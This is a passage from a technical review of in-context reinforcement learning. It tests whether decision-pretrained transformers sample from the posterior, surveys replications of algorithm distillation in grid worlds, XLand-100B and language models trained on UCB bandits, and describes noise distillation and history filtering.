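| DPT | 56 of 56 | not testable |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

GDPT passed only two tests, both in Bernoulli bandits with contexts it had gathered online. The evidence in that setting is generally weaker. Five of the other 13 tests had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, so they would not count as failures after a standard correction for running 15 tests.

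These failures did not necessarily reduce reward by much. In Gaussian bandits, GDPT performed almost as well as Thompson sampling online and offline, and DPT′ came close offline. Good decisions are therefore weak evidence that a model samples from the posterior.

The drift in DPT′ is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because its reward labels always come from the best arm. The model learns how much an arm pays when it is the best arm, rather than how much it pays on average. In the earlier example, arm A is safe and arm B pays with probability 0.9 in 40% of tasks and 0.1 in the rest. A perfectly trained DPT′ picks B with probability 0.4, then generates a payout with probability 0.9 instead of B's average of 0.42. Adding the sampled arm and reward to the context raises the average probability of choosing B from 0.40 to 0.55. GDPT trains on rewards from both good and bad arms, so its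 failures are stronger evidence.

### How large the departures are

Nearly all the p-values are tiny, and many are below 10^−300, but with 5,000 samples even a very small shift can produce a tiny p-value. A standardised effect size can be calculated from the p-value, because the test statistic equals the number of samples times the square of the effect size. This effect size is the average shift divided by its standard deviation across contexts, for the combination of arms in which the shift is clearest.

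For example, sorting offline contexts of 50 interactions in the Gaussian bandit produced a p-value of 2.9 × 10^−112 for DPT. This corresponds to a test statistic of about 525 and an effect of √(525 / 5,000) = 0.32 standard deviations. With five arms, an effect of 0.04 is enough to reject the null hypothesis. The table gives the range of effects for DPT across context lengths and deployment modes.

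| Bandit | Sorted contexts | Replaced rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.32 to 0.51 | 0.46 to more than 0.53 |
| Bernoulli | 0.27 to 0.44 | not tested |
| Linear | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.08 to 0.22 |

The shifts are therefore well above the detection limit, but usually no more than about half the variation between contexts. Standardised effects don't measure how many percentage points the probabilities moved. An effect of 0.32 means an average shift of 0.6 points if the shift in an arm's probability typically varies by 2 points between contexts, and 6 points if it varies by 20. The appendix plots each arm's drift and the distance from Thompson sampling's action probabilities, but the tables contain only p-values.

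The altered contexts were also unlike those in training. The noise in the replaced rewards was uniform between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58 before centring, compared with 0.3 in the training data. Fifty rewards would almost never occur in ascending order by chance. Neither change would affect a posterior sampler with the assumed type of noise, so the failures are still evidence against exact posterior sampling. But a network might follow Bayes' rule closely on ordinary contexts and depart from it only on these unusual ones. GDPT's drift tests are less open to this objection because the model generates the continuations itself.

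Chen and colleagues also checked whether sensitivity to order was the main cause. Their original models received each interaction's position, which Lee and colleagues had left out. For the Gaussian bandit, Chen and colleagues built versions of DPT and DPT′ without positions, in which every interaction could influence every other and the model averaged the results. Sorting had no effect on these versions, as their design guarantees, but both still failed every replacement test, and DPT′ failed every drift test.

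The effect sizes are more mixed. With online contexts, the new design reduced DPT's response to replaced rewards from more than 0.53 standard deviations to between 0.21 and 0.29. For DPT′ with offline contexts of 50 interactions, the response grew from 0.13 to 0.47. Ignoring order removes one source of error, but the network can still respond to the spread of the rewards, which is irrelevant.

A more useful measure would be how much worse a model predicts than an exact Bayesian calculation. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) propose this measure for language models in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They proved that the average loss from using a single ordering of the data consists of the error that remains after averaging the predictions over all orderings, plus the extra loss from relying on just one.

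For example, suppose the correct probability is 0.5 and a model gives 0.6 for one ordering and 0.4 for another. Each prediction has an expected excess loss of 0.03 bits, but their average has none. After 256 examples, two Qwen2.5 models had an excess loss of 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction on simple tasks with two or four outcomes. The larger model did better on both tasks. These results concern language models, but the same measurement would work for DPT in small bandits, where computers can calculate the posterior accurately.

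Chen and colleagues tested only bandits and left tasks with states to future work, so their results don't show whether DPT departs from posterior sampling in Dark Room or in robot control. Bandit experiments also can't show whether the model keeps the same guess about the task for a whole episode, a question that arises in tasks with states.

### Narrowing action distributions in Vintix II

Evidence from more complex tasks seems at first to favour posterior sampling. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a DPT model with 928 million weights on tasks such as robot control, driving and heating. These tasks have continuous actions, so the model produces each action by gradually transforming random noise. Running the model repeatedly on the same input therefore draws samples from its action distribution.

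For each of several tasks, Polubarov and colleagues held the current observation fixed and gave the model 0, 10, 100 or 500 steps of demonstrator data. They drew 100 actions at each context length and plotted them in two dimensions. The actions were widely spread when the context was empty and formed narrow peaks when it was long. They describe this pattern as consistent with posterior sampling.

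A posterior sampler's distribution should narrow, but many other methods produce narrowing too. In the two-task bandit, an overconfident player might count every result twice, and a cautious one might give every result half its proper weight. After one unpaid pull of A, a correct sampler gives A a probability of 0.1, the overconfident player gives it 0.012, and the cautious one gives it 0.25. All three usually become more certain as evidence accumulates, so a plot of narrowing distributions would not distinguish them.

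The drift test would detect both players' errors, because each player's average probability for A changes when it imagines pulling B and updates on the result. The overconfident player's average rises from 0.012 to 0.055, and the cautious player's falls from 0.25 to 0.22. How quickly uncertainty shrinks with more data also matters. Falck and colleagues tested this separately in language models and found that uncertainty did not shrink in the way Bayesian learning predicts.

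A posterior sampler's distribution should also widen sometimes, as it does in this bandit when a failure of B cancels out a failure of A. Contexts with conflicting evidence would therefore be a stricter test than increasingly long demonstrations from one expert.

Because the demonstrations contain the expert's actions, a model could also narrow its distribution by copying what the expert did in similar situations, without using the rewards. The training contexts came from demonstrators that already knew how to do the task, with varying amounts of random noise added to their actions. This violates the condition in Lee and colleagues' theorem that the context policy has no hidden knowledge. Replacing the rewards in a demonstration while keeping the actions would show how much the model relies on each.

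## Replications: small grid worlds, XLand-100B and language models

Nearly all the grid-world results so far come from the two teams that introduced the methods. Other groups have since trained their own versions, some in the same small worlds and some on far larger sets of tasks. The bandit results have held up well, for example in Lin, Bai and Mei's experiments. Other groups have also made algorithm distillation work in the original grid worlds, though it needs careful tuning. Both methods have done much worse on harder tasks.

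### Rebuilding algorithm distillation from the paper

Levoso Fernández knew of no open-source implementation of algorithm distillation when he planned his interpretability project. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) point out in *XLand-100B* that nobody had published a suitable collection of learning histories, so every group had to generate its own, which made the methods harder to reproduce. They implemented algorithm distillation from the description in the 2022 paper, but could build on Lee and colleagues' code for the decision-pretrained transformer.

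The numbers behind the original learning curves were also missing, so Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, used a program that reads values off a picture of a graph. They estimated that Laskin and colleagues' model had reached a return of about 1.81 out of 2 in Dark Key-to-Door.

Zisman and colleagues rebuilt algorithm distillation as a baseline for a modified transformer. Their source algorithm was tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each square. The transformer had 20 million weights, far more than the original. Dark Room episodes lasted 50 steps instead of 20, and they tested every model only on goals absent from its training data.

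With well-chosen settings, the baseline solved both Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door. This confirms the central 2022 result with a different source algorithm and a stricter separation of training and test tasks.

### How much tuning the baseline needed

Those settings were hard to find. Zisman and colleagues randomly sampled hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, including the learning rate, the context length, the amount of label smoothing and the interval between kept episodes. They trained one model for 10,000 updates in each trial, then calculated the expected score of the best model after a given number of trials. This calculation shows both how much searching a method needs and how well it can perform.

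In Dark Room, with 60 training goals and 1,000 learning histories, algorithm distillation needed more than 400 trials of different settings to produce a near-optimal model, while the modified transformer needed just over 20. If one combination of settings in 20 works, 20 random trials have a 64% chance of including a good one. A search needs 400 trials for about the same chance when only one combination in 400 works.

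The design of the search probably makes the baseline look somewhat worse than it is in practice. The search covered very wide ranges, including settings an experienced user would not try, such as randomly dropping up to 90% of the values in the embeddings. The limit of 10,000 updates also penalizes models that learn slowly but would eventually succeed.

Even so, the result fits other findings on learning from context. Zisman and colleagues cite evidence that transformers pick up simple patterns first, and that the ability to learn from context can appear late and fade as training continues. Both changes are hard to predict from the training loss, which is unsurprising in algorithm distillation because predicting the source agent's improvement lowers the loss only slightly.

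### A built-in lookup for earlier visits

The modification is an n-gram induction head. An induction head is an attention pattern that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item in the context and retrieves what came next. Transformers can develop such heads during training, but Zisman and colleagues hard-coded the pattern in an extra layer, so the model only had to learn how to use the retrieved information.

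Suppose the agent is in column 4 of row 6, and on an earlier visit to that square it moved right and got a reward. The head finds the earlier visit and retrieves the following step, which contains the move and the reward. A head for sequences of length two retrieves a step only if the last two items match. If several places in the context match, the head divides its attention equally among them. The researchers tried matching positions alone and matching positions together with the preceding action and reward.

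Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so the 3D tasks in Miniworld needed an extra network that converts each image into a 4 × 4 grid of code numbers. It assigns the same codes to nearly identical views. Two images match if all 16 numbers are equal.

| Environment | Training goals | Algorithm distillation | With the n-gram layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 10 | did not generalise | did not generalise |
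| Dark Room | 20 or 30 | levelled off at a lower return | near-optimal after about 15 trials |
| Dark Room | 60 | near-optimal after more than 400 trials | near-optimal after just over 20 trials |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 100 | levelled off at a lower return | near-optimal |
| Miniworld version of Dark Room | 30 | levelled off at a lower return | near-optimal |

In a separate Dark Key-to-Door comparison, the modified model did about as well with 128 training goals as algorithm distillation did with 512. The baseline's difficulty with 100 goals is consistent with the original task-count experiment.

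Zisman and colleagues also report that their method needs 27 times less data than the original. They compare 750 histories of 200 episodes, or 7.5 million steps, with the 2,048 histories of 2,000 episodes, or 204.8 million steps, in the single-actor experiment of 2022. Their histories are 10 times shorter, probably because tabular Q-learning solves a small grid quickly, so using fewer histories accounts for only a factor of 2.7. Laskin and colleagues never claimed that 204.8 million steps was the minimum. The fourfold reduction in training goals is better evidence, because both models came from the same study.

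A control experiment showed that the matches themselves cause the improvement. When the researchers shuffled the attention pattern so that the head retrieved the wrong steps, the best expected return in the Miniworld version of Dark Room was 0.51, compared with 0.52 for the baseline. Matching longer sequences brought no clear benefit, as heads that matched one, two or three items scored between 0.71 and 0.76.

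A head that matches a single state retrieves what happened the last time the agent was in that state, which is close to what Marks's simple rule requires. The success of the n-gram layer therefore supports his view that a model can do well in these small worlds mainly by looking up past rewards.

### Null results in robot and video-game tasks

*Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) tested algorithm distillation and the decision-pretrained transformer on a wider range of tasks and compared them with a model that keeps past experience in an external store. At each step, this model searches the store for short stretches that resemble the current situation, giving preference to those from episodes with high returns. It also takes the latest 50 steps as direct input, whereas the other two methods had contexts of two full episodes, or 200 to 2,000 steps.

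The retrieval model clearly outperformed both methods in the grid worlds, which included Dark Room, Dark Key-to-Door and a set of mazes. It also earned more reward than the others on held-out tasks in Meta-World and DMControl, which simulate robots, and in the Procgen video games. However, none of the methods improved from one episode to the next in these three environments.

The small number of episodes and the benchmarks' few distinct tasks may have contributed to this. Two episodes is the lower end of the range that Laskin and colleagues found sufficient in a grid world. Procgen has only 16 games, while algorithm distillation needed hundreds of training tasks even for finding a key and a door. The null result shows that the grid-world method doesn't carry over to robotics or video games without changes, but it doesn't rule out in-context improvement there.

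*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a smaller negative result in a version of Dark Room with obstacles that the agent should avoid. The researchers compared ordinary algorithm distillation with a variant trained on artificial learning histories, made by adding random actions to a single policy. The variant failed to generalise to environments outside its training distribution. They explain that random deviations from a good path don't show how an agent learns to avoid obstacles.

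### Learning histories for nearly 30,000 tasks

XLand-100B is the largest test of the two methods on a single family of tasks. It uses XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world in which the agent can move, pick up and place objects, and open doors. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 area around it. Each task has a hidden goal and up to nine hidden rules. A rule might replace two adjacent objects with a new one. In a hard task, the agent has to trigger several rules in the right order to create the object it needs.

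XLand-MiniGrid puts the objects in new positions each episode, so an agent that returns to the square where it last received a reward will usually find nothing there. To improve, it has to remember what it did with which objects. This makes the environment a better test than Dark Room of whether a model can learn more than a location. On the simplest tasks, however, an agent could still use a similar shortcut, such as going to the kind of object that brought the last reward.

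Nikulin and colleagues collected the data in three stages:

1. They trained one PPO agent with a recurrent network on about 65,000 tasks at once, for 25 billion steps. This agent could see the goal and the rules. Without this stage, PPO often failed to solve the hard tasks in the time available, and on the hardest it never received a reward.
2. They hid the goal and the rules and trained a separate copy of the agent on each of 30,000 tasks for a billion steps. Each copy acted in 8,192 parallel environments, and the researchers recorded the first 32.
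3. They removed about 1,000 tasks in which training had crashed or the final return was below 0.3. They then ran each final agent through its own learning history and recorded the action it would have taken at every step. These actions serve as labels for the decision-pretrained transformer.

XLand-100B covers 28,876 tasks, 2.5 billion episodes and 112.6 billion steps. Collecting it took 50,000 GPU hours, or about 1.7 hours per task. A smaller dataset, XLand-Trivial-20B, comes from training PPO from scratch on 10,000 tasks without any rules.

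The labels only approximate optimal actions. Nikulin and colleagues checked them against the actions the agents took, and the two agreed increasingly often towards the end of the histories, as they should if the labels come from the finished agent.

Because of the first stage, many of the agents already did well at the start of the second, so their histories contain less improvement than a beginner's would. Nikulin and colleagues acknowledge that this could hurt algorithm distillation's performance.

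### Algorithm distillation on XLand-100B

Nikulin and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million weights and contexts of up to 4,096 steps. They tested three models of each kind on 1,024 new tasks, with 500 episodes per task.

Algorithm distillation improved in context on both datasets. On new tasks from the trivial set, the average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.40 over the 500 episodes. The models trained on the full dataset reached a similar level but improved faster. The researchers suggest that training on more complex tasks helped these models learn faster.

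This reproduces the basic 2022 finding on tasks that an agent can't solve by remembering a location, but the gain is much smaller than in the original grid worlds. The source agents for the trivial set finished with an average return of 0.92, so algorithm distillation closed only about a fifth of the gap between its starting level and theirs.

Nikulin and colleagues examined how difficulty affected algorithm distillation on 1,024 of the training tasks. The model did well on tasks with few rules and got steadily worse as the number of rules grew, although the source agents had learned to solve the hard tasks too. Because the model had trained on these tasks, the failure shows that it had not fully learned what was in its data, and can't be a problem of generalisation alone.

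One likely reason is too little training. In another experiment, returns on new tasks rose as the number of training tasks grew from 100 to 3,000. Nikulin and colleagues conclude that a single pass through the full dataset is clearly not enough, but longer training was too expensive for them. They also call for architectures that learn more from the same amount of data.

The way the histories were recorded may be another reason. Each history contains about 2,700 episodes, and a context of 1,024 steps holds about 23 of them. If an agent's return rose evenly from 0.3 to 0.9 over its whole history, it would rise by only 0.005 within such a context. Unless the training data skip episodes, predicting this improvement would then reduce the transformer's training loss by almost nothing. Moeini and colleagues cite supporting evidence that the rate of improvement in the training histories directly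 affects how quickly the trained model improves on a new task.

The parallel environments add to the difficulty. In the original grid-world experiments, each recorded actor shared its weights with 99 others. Here it shared them with 8,191, so the history contains only about one eight-thousandth of the experience that improved the agent. The transformer would have to learn as much from that fraction to improve at the same rate.

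### Why the decision-pretrained transformer failed

The decision-pretrained transformer showed no in-context improvement on either dataset, even on the trivial tasks. Nikulin and colleagues blame partial observability, meaning that the current observation leaves out part of the current situation that affects which action is best.

The researchers tested this explanation in Dark Key-to-Door. In the usual version, the agent observes its position but not whether it has already found the key. The best move from a given square is towards the key before the agent has found it and towards the door afterwards. The decision-pretrained transformer receives only the current position and an unordered set of past interactions, so it can't determine which move is best. In the researchers' implementation, the context also contained only finished episodes, so the input didn't show whether the agent had picked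 up the key in the current episode.

The decision-pretrained transformer was trained on 2,424 combinations of key and door, with optimal actions as labels. When every state included a signal for whether the agent had the key, the model reached the optimal return of 2. Without the signal, the return stopped at 1 because the model found the key but not the door. Algorithm distillation doesn't have this problem, since its input contains the steps of the current episode in order.

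The experiment shows that partial observability can seriously impair learning, but it may not fully explain the failure on XLand-100B. Without the signal, the model in Dark Key-to-Door still learned half of the task, while the model trained on XLand data learned nothing measurable. An agent in XLand has more to remember, including where it has already looked and which rules it has triggered. The labels also came from a recurrent agent, which could base its choices on earlier observations that the transformer didn't receive.

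The weakness may also come more from this version of the method than from its training target. The version in Lee and colleagues' theorem also receives the states and actions of the current episode, which could show whether the agent has passed over the key. In the 2026 paper on recurrent algorithm distillation, the decision-pretrained transformer outperformed algorithm distillation in Dark Key-to-Door. Results in this small world evidently depend on implementation details.

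### Language models trained on the records of UCB

Several groups have applied the idea to language models, which already learn from examples in their input but often explore poorly. These groups describe a bandit in words, let UCB play it, and fine-tune the model to choose the same arms. When the model predicts only the actions, the loss is the same as in algorithm distillation.

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark in *EVOLvE* with 16 ordinary bandits and two contextual ones, where the best arm depends on the user. The model recommends videos or clothes in the ordinary bandits. In the contextual ones, it recommends films to users whose tastes the researchers estimated from real ratings.

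The untuned models explored very little. On bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, UCB's share of pulls on the best arm rose from 33% after 100 rounds to 65% after 1,000. The share for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose only from 9% to 11%, even though its prompt summarized the results for each arm.

Nie and colleagues then fine-tuned Flash on UCB's choices, using 50 recorded runs for the ordinary bandits and 200 for the contextual ones. They measured success by win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which a model earned significantly more reward than the other model. A statistical tie doesn't count as a win, so even the best algorithm scores below 100%.

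| Model | Ordinary bandits | Contextual bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, full history in the prompt | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Flash, fine-tuned on full histories | 65.6% | 28.6% |
| Flash, fine-tuned with UCB's calculations in the prompt | 28.3% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best result without examples or fine-tuning | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| UCB or its contextual version | 90.6% | 96.4% |

Fine-tuning made the small model better than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, but still worse than UCB. The paper is inconsistent about whether the prompt for the 28.3% result contained UCB's calculations or only each arm's average reward and number of pulls.

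The score of 89.3% is the highest of any language model in the table, but it is the least informative about what the model learned. An ordinary program had already calculated the estimated reward and the exploration bonus for every film, so the model only had to add the two numbers for each film and pick the film with the largest sum. The 65.6% on ordinary bandits is better evidence of distillation, because that model had to work from a plain list of past choices and rewards.

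The fine-tuned model also transferred to harder problems. After training on runs with five arms and a large gap between the best arm and the rest, it had a win rate of 48.4% on bandits with 20 arms and a small gap. Without fine-tuning, Flash had a win rate of 34.0%.

To see whether regret would level off, Nie and colleagues fitted the following curve to the results:

f(T) = λ₁ (log T)^α / Δ + βT + λ₂

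T is the number of rounds and Δ is the gap between the two best arms. The fit determines the other constants. If β is zero, regret grows ever more slowly, as it does for UCB. If β is 0.1, the model keeps losing 0.1 per round, or 100 over a thousand rounds. With fine-tuning, Flash's regret came to grow ever more slowly. The smaller Gemma models, which the researchers did not fine-tune, kept losing at a steady rate with nearly every kind of prompt.

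### Knowing the algorithm and following it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* why training on actions can help a model that already knows UCB. They asked Gemma 2 27B to write out the algorithm, calculate each arm's score and then act on the result. The calculations identified the right arm 87% of the time. In those cases, the model chose that arm in only 21% of rounds, and in 58% it chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried.

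They then fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model on 32,000 UCB runs of 50 rounds each, once with UCB's calculations written out and once with the actions alone. Both versions had about as much regret as UCB. The version with actions alone is closer to algorithm distillation, and its result shows that the model can imitate UCB without the written calculations. However, Schmied and colleagues say that 50 rounds are too few for bandits with 20 arms.

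### Longer runs and unfamiliar rewards

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, looked more closely at what such models learn. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on 32,000 single decisions from 50-round UCB runs, each with the full calculation written out. The prompt gave the number of pulls and the average reward for each of five arms. In a second method, they rewarded the model for choosing the same arm as UCB, so it could develop its own way of reaching the answer.

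The table shows results for the larger model over 64 test runs of 300 rounds, six times as long as in training. The last column counts the runs in which an agent never chose the best arm from round 150 onwards.

| Agent | Average reward | Best arm chosen | Best arm abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 runs |
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 runs |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3 runs |
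| Fine-tuned on UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 runs |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 6 runs |

Both trained models matched or slightly exceeded UCB, even on runs much longer than those in training. Chen and colleagues warn that the models did this by exploring less, and that they stopped choosing the best arm more often. But the counts are small, and the fine-tuned model stopped choosing the best arm in only one more run than UCB, which could easily be chance. The untrained model never stopped choosing it, but mainly because it kept switching between arms, and so it earned the least.

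The written reasoning of the model that was rewarded for matching UCB gives clearer evidence of reduced exploration. In 98% of its answers, this model used a formula in which the exploration bonus depends only on how often it has pulled the arm in question:

bonus = C √(ln(n + 1) / n)

UCB uses ln t, where t is the round number, instead of ln(n + 1). Suppose an arm gave −0.5 on its only pull and C is 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues used. Under UCB, the arm's score rises from 0.26 in round 10 to 0.69 in round 300, when an arm that averaged 0.5 over 200 pulls would score only 0.58. Under the model's formula, the first arm's score stays at −0.08, so one unlucky pull can permanently rule it out.

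Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the reward. Late in a run, UCB nearly always picks the arm with the highest average, so a model can collect most of the reward by doing the same. Early in training, the model used the correct formula but made arithmetic errors, and it later switched to the greedier one.

Transfer to new kinds of rewards depended on the training data. The model fine-tuned on normally distributed rewards followed UCB closely in every test environment. The model fine-tuned on rewards of 0 or 1 did so only when the test rewards were also 0 or 1. When rewards could be negative, which never happened in its training data, it made systematic errors in simple arithmetic and then often did not use the results. UCB works the same way for both kinds of reward, so this model had not learned the algorithm in its general form.

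These language models all date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the scores without fine-tuning are out of date. The comparisons between training methods are more likely to remain valid, although they cover only bandits. None of the three studies fine-tuned a language model on learning histories from a task like Dark Room, in which actions change the state.

### Results of each rerun

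| Rerun | What it reproduced | What it did not reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Zisman and colleagues, algorithm distillation | near-optimal returns on new goals in Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door | reliable training without a long search for settings; good returns from few training goals |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, both methods | nothing outside the grid worlds | improvement over episodes in Meta-World, DMControl and Procgen |
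| Nikulin and colleagues, algorithm distillation | improvement on new XLand tasks, from about 0.28 to 0.40 | returns close to the source algorithm's; success on tasks with many rules |
| Nikulin and colleagues, decision-pretrained transformer | optimal return in Dark Key-to-Door with a signal for the key | any improvement on XLand tasks; finding the door without the signal |
| Nie and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash | slowing growth of regret; transfer from 5 to 20 arms | UCB's win rate |
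| *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Gemma 2 | regret close to UCB's over 50 rounds | not tested on longer runs |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 | regret close to UCB's over 300 rounds | correct calculations with negative rewards after training on rewards of 0 or 1 |

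## Training data without a good source algorithm or optimal labels

Generating training data usually takes more resources than any other part of algorithm distillation or the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), because each training task usually needs its own reinforcement-learning run to produce either learning histories or good action labels.

Records of mediocre behaviour are much easier to find than good source algorithms or optimal labels. Large companies often keep extensive databases of what non-expert users did, as Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*. To learn from such records, some researchers construct or select examples worth imitating, while others change the training loss so that the model learns which recorded actions were good.

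### Artificial histories from a noisy demonstrator

Noise distillation imitates the look of a learning history without any learning. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, start with a fixed policy that can already do the task, called the demonstrator. At each step, the program takes a random action with probability ε and the demonstrator's action otherwise. ε starts at 1 and falls by a small, constant amount after every action. It reaches 0 after nine tenths of the data, and the last tenth contains no noise. For a history of T steps, the schedule is

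ε_t = max(0, 1 − t / (0.9·T))

The returns therefore rise from the level of random behaviour to the demonstrator's. The transformer trains on these histories with the usual algorithm distillation loss.

With optimal demonstrators, the trained models improved in context on held-out tasks in Dark Room, Dark Key-to-Door and the Watermaze. In the two grid worlds, they did about as well as models trained on real learning histories, while expert distillation did much worse. The method doesn't need learning runs, but it still needs a demonstrator for each task. Zisman and colleagues used a program that knew where the goal was in the grid worlds, but had to train PPO agents for the Watermaze. The method also used a lot of data, with 25,000 episodes for each of 65 Dark Room goals.

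They then simulated weak demonstrators by stopping the schedule before ε reached zero, so that even the best episodes contained many random actions.

| Environment | Final ε | Demonstrator's return | Model's return | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 0.5 | 6.36 | 14.08 | 120% |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.74 | 74% |
| Watermaze | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 76% |

The Dark Room demonstrator earned 40% of the optimal return, while the model reached nearly 90%. These gains are real, but the demonstrators' errors were especially easy to filter out. With ε at 0.5 and five actions, the demonstrator makes its intended move 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best action remains the most common one, so a model that favours common actions will remove much of the noise.

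Zisman and colleagues also trained a network to copy a noisy policy and used the copy as the demonstrator. The results were just as good, but an accurate copy makes random mistakes at the same rate as the original policy, so the best action is still its most common one. A demonstrator with a systematic fault, such as always taking a long detour, would repeat the fault even in its least noisy episodes.

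The speed of the schedule also affects performance. In Dark Key-to-Door, with a demonstrator that earned half the optimal return, 2,000 episodes per task gave the best results. With 200, the model still beat the demonstrator but by less, probably because the data contained too little exploration. Performance also fell with 4,000 and 10,000 episodes, and Zisman and colleagues suggest that slow schedules make the improvement hard for the model to detect.

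However, the improvement was hard to see even at the best speed, because ε fell by only 0.000007 per action, or about 0.001 over the model's 160-step context. Predicting such a small change would barely reduce the training loss. The model more likely learned to infer the positions of the key and door from the rewards, and to act about as competently as the agent in its context.

Fully random behaviour can be dangerous for a robot or a car. Zisman and colleagues therefore also tried starting with ε at 0.5 and found no difference in the results. Their experiments covered only discrete actions. With continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the program can blend the two actions instead of choosing between them:

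a = (1 − ε) · a_demonstrator + ε · a_random

If ε is 0.25, the demonstrator's force is 0.8, and the random force is −0.4, then the robot applies 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. The Vintix models use noise distillation on continuous-control tasks at a much larger scale.

### Optimal labels from random behaviour

*Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) introduced state-action distillation, which uses random actions instead of a demonstrator to produce both the contexts and the labels for DPT. For each possible action in a state, the program takes that action, continues at random for a fixed number of steps, and records the discounted return. The action with the highest return becomes the state's label. In navigation tasks, if no action leads to the goal in time, the program discards the state and draws another.

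This works in simple navigation because a random walker that starts closer to the goal tends to reach it sooner. Suppose a corridor has five squares with the goal at one end, each move that ends on the goal earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If an agent three squares from the goal moves randomly after its next step, its expected discounted return is 1.62 if that step is towards the goal and 0.95 if it is away.

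The method assumes that the best first action for an agent that continues at random is also the best for an agent that continues optimally, which is often false. Suppose going left gives a reward of 0.5 at once, while going right gives 1 only if the agent then makes two more correct choices, each between two actions. Going right is worth 1 to a skilled agent but 0.25 to a random one, so the method would label the state "left". Chen and Paternain limit their claims to bandits and grid worlds with a single reward. They note that with two rewards, whether the assumption holds depends on the sizes of the rewards and the discount factor.

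The trust horizon measures how much random experience a reliable label requires. In a bandit, it is the smallest number of times the program has pulled any arm. If rewards lie between −B and B and the best arm's mean exceeds the next one's by Δ, the label is correct with probability at least 1 − δ when

N ≥ (8B² / Δ²) · ln((1 + √(1 − δ)) / δ)

With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, a gap of 0.3 requires about 330 pulls per arm and a gap of 0.1 requires about 2,900. The proof compares the best arm with one other arm at a time, so a strict guarantee against many arms would need somewhat more pulls.

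In tasks with states, the trust horizon is the number of random steps after the first action. In a 7 × 7 Dark Room, a horizon of seven steps gave the best results. A shorter horizon produced labels only for squares near the goal, while a longer one also produced labels for distant squares, where a lucky random walk can make the wrong action look best.

The resulting models came within 19% of the performance of a DPT model trained on truly optimal labels offline, and within 12% online, averaged over two bandits, two sizes of Dark Room and Miniworld. In Miniworld, they reached only about half that model's performance. Chen and Paternain also report that their method beat its best competitor by 236% offline and 135% online, but this comparison is less informative because they trained all the competitors on uniformly random data, which gives algorithm distillation no improvement to imitate and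 leaves DPT with random labels.

The main practical restriction is that the program must be able to place the agent in any state and try every action from there, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with a database of past behaviour. The method also works only with discrete actions.

### Filtering out poor learning histories

If histories from a source algorithm already exist, the cheapest remedy is to choose among them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give every history two scores. With R_max as the highest return available in the task, these are

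improvement = (mean return + highest return − lowest return) / (2 · R_max)

stability = 1 − (average size of the drops between consecutive episodes) / R_max

The program adds the scores and rescales the sums within each task into selection probabilities, from 0 for the worst history to 1 for the best. It goes through the histories repeatedly until the new dataset is as large as the old one, so good histories appear several times.

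The table applies these rules to three invented histories of four episodes each, with a highest possible return of 1.

| History | Returns | Improvement | Stability | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady learner | 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Erratic learner | 0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 32% |
| Random agent | 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0% |

The random agent scores higher on stability than the erratic learner because its performance is always low and can't fall far. This helps explain why neither score works well alone. In Dark Room, Chen and colleagues got better results by weighting the two scores similarly than by relying almost entirely on one.

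They collected 100 PPO histories per task and tested the filter with algorithm distillation, DPT and the planning method of Son and colleagues. The table shows the average increase in return over the whole test, which reflects both faster learning and a higher final return. The first three rows cover four versions of Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door, and the last row covers eight Meta-World tasks with a simulated robot arm.

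| Training data | Algorithm distillation | DPT | Planning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All PPO histories | 8.8% | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| 30% of histories from random agents | 27.8% | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| First half of the histories only | 11.2% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| Meta-World | 11.7% | not tested | 46.2% |

A few large gains account for much of these averages. With random agents in the data, filtering improved algorithm distillation by 91% in standard Dark Room, but by about 7% on average in the other three environments. In Dark Key-to-Door, algorithm distillation gained less than 2% with or without the random agents. The filter is therefore most useful when some runs have clearly failed. It also needs many histories per task, but reducing the number of runs would save more computation.

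### Weighting recorded actions by their advantage

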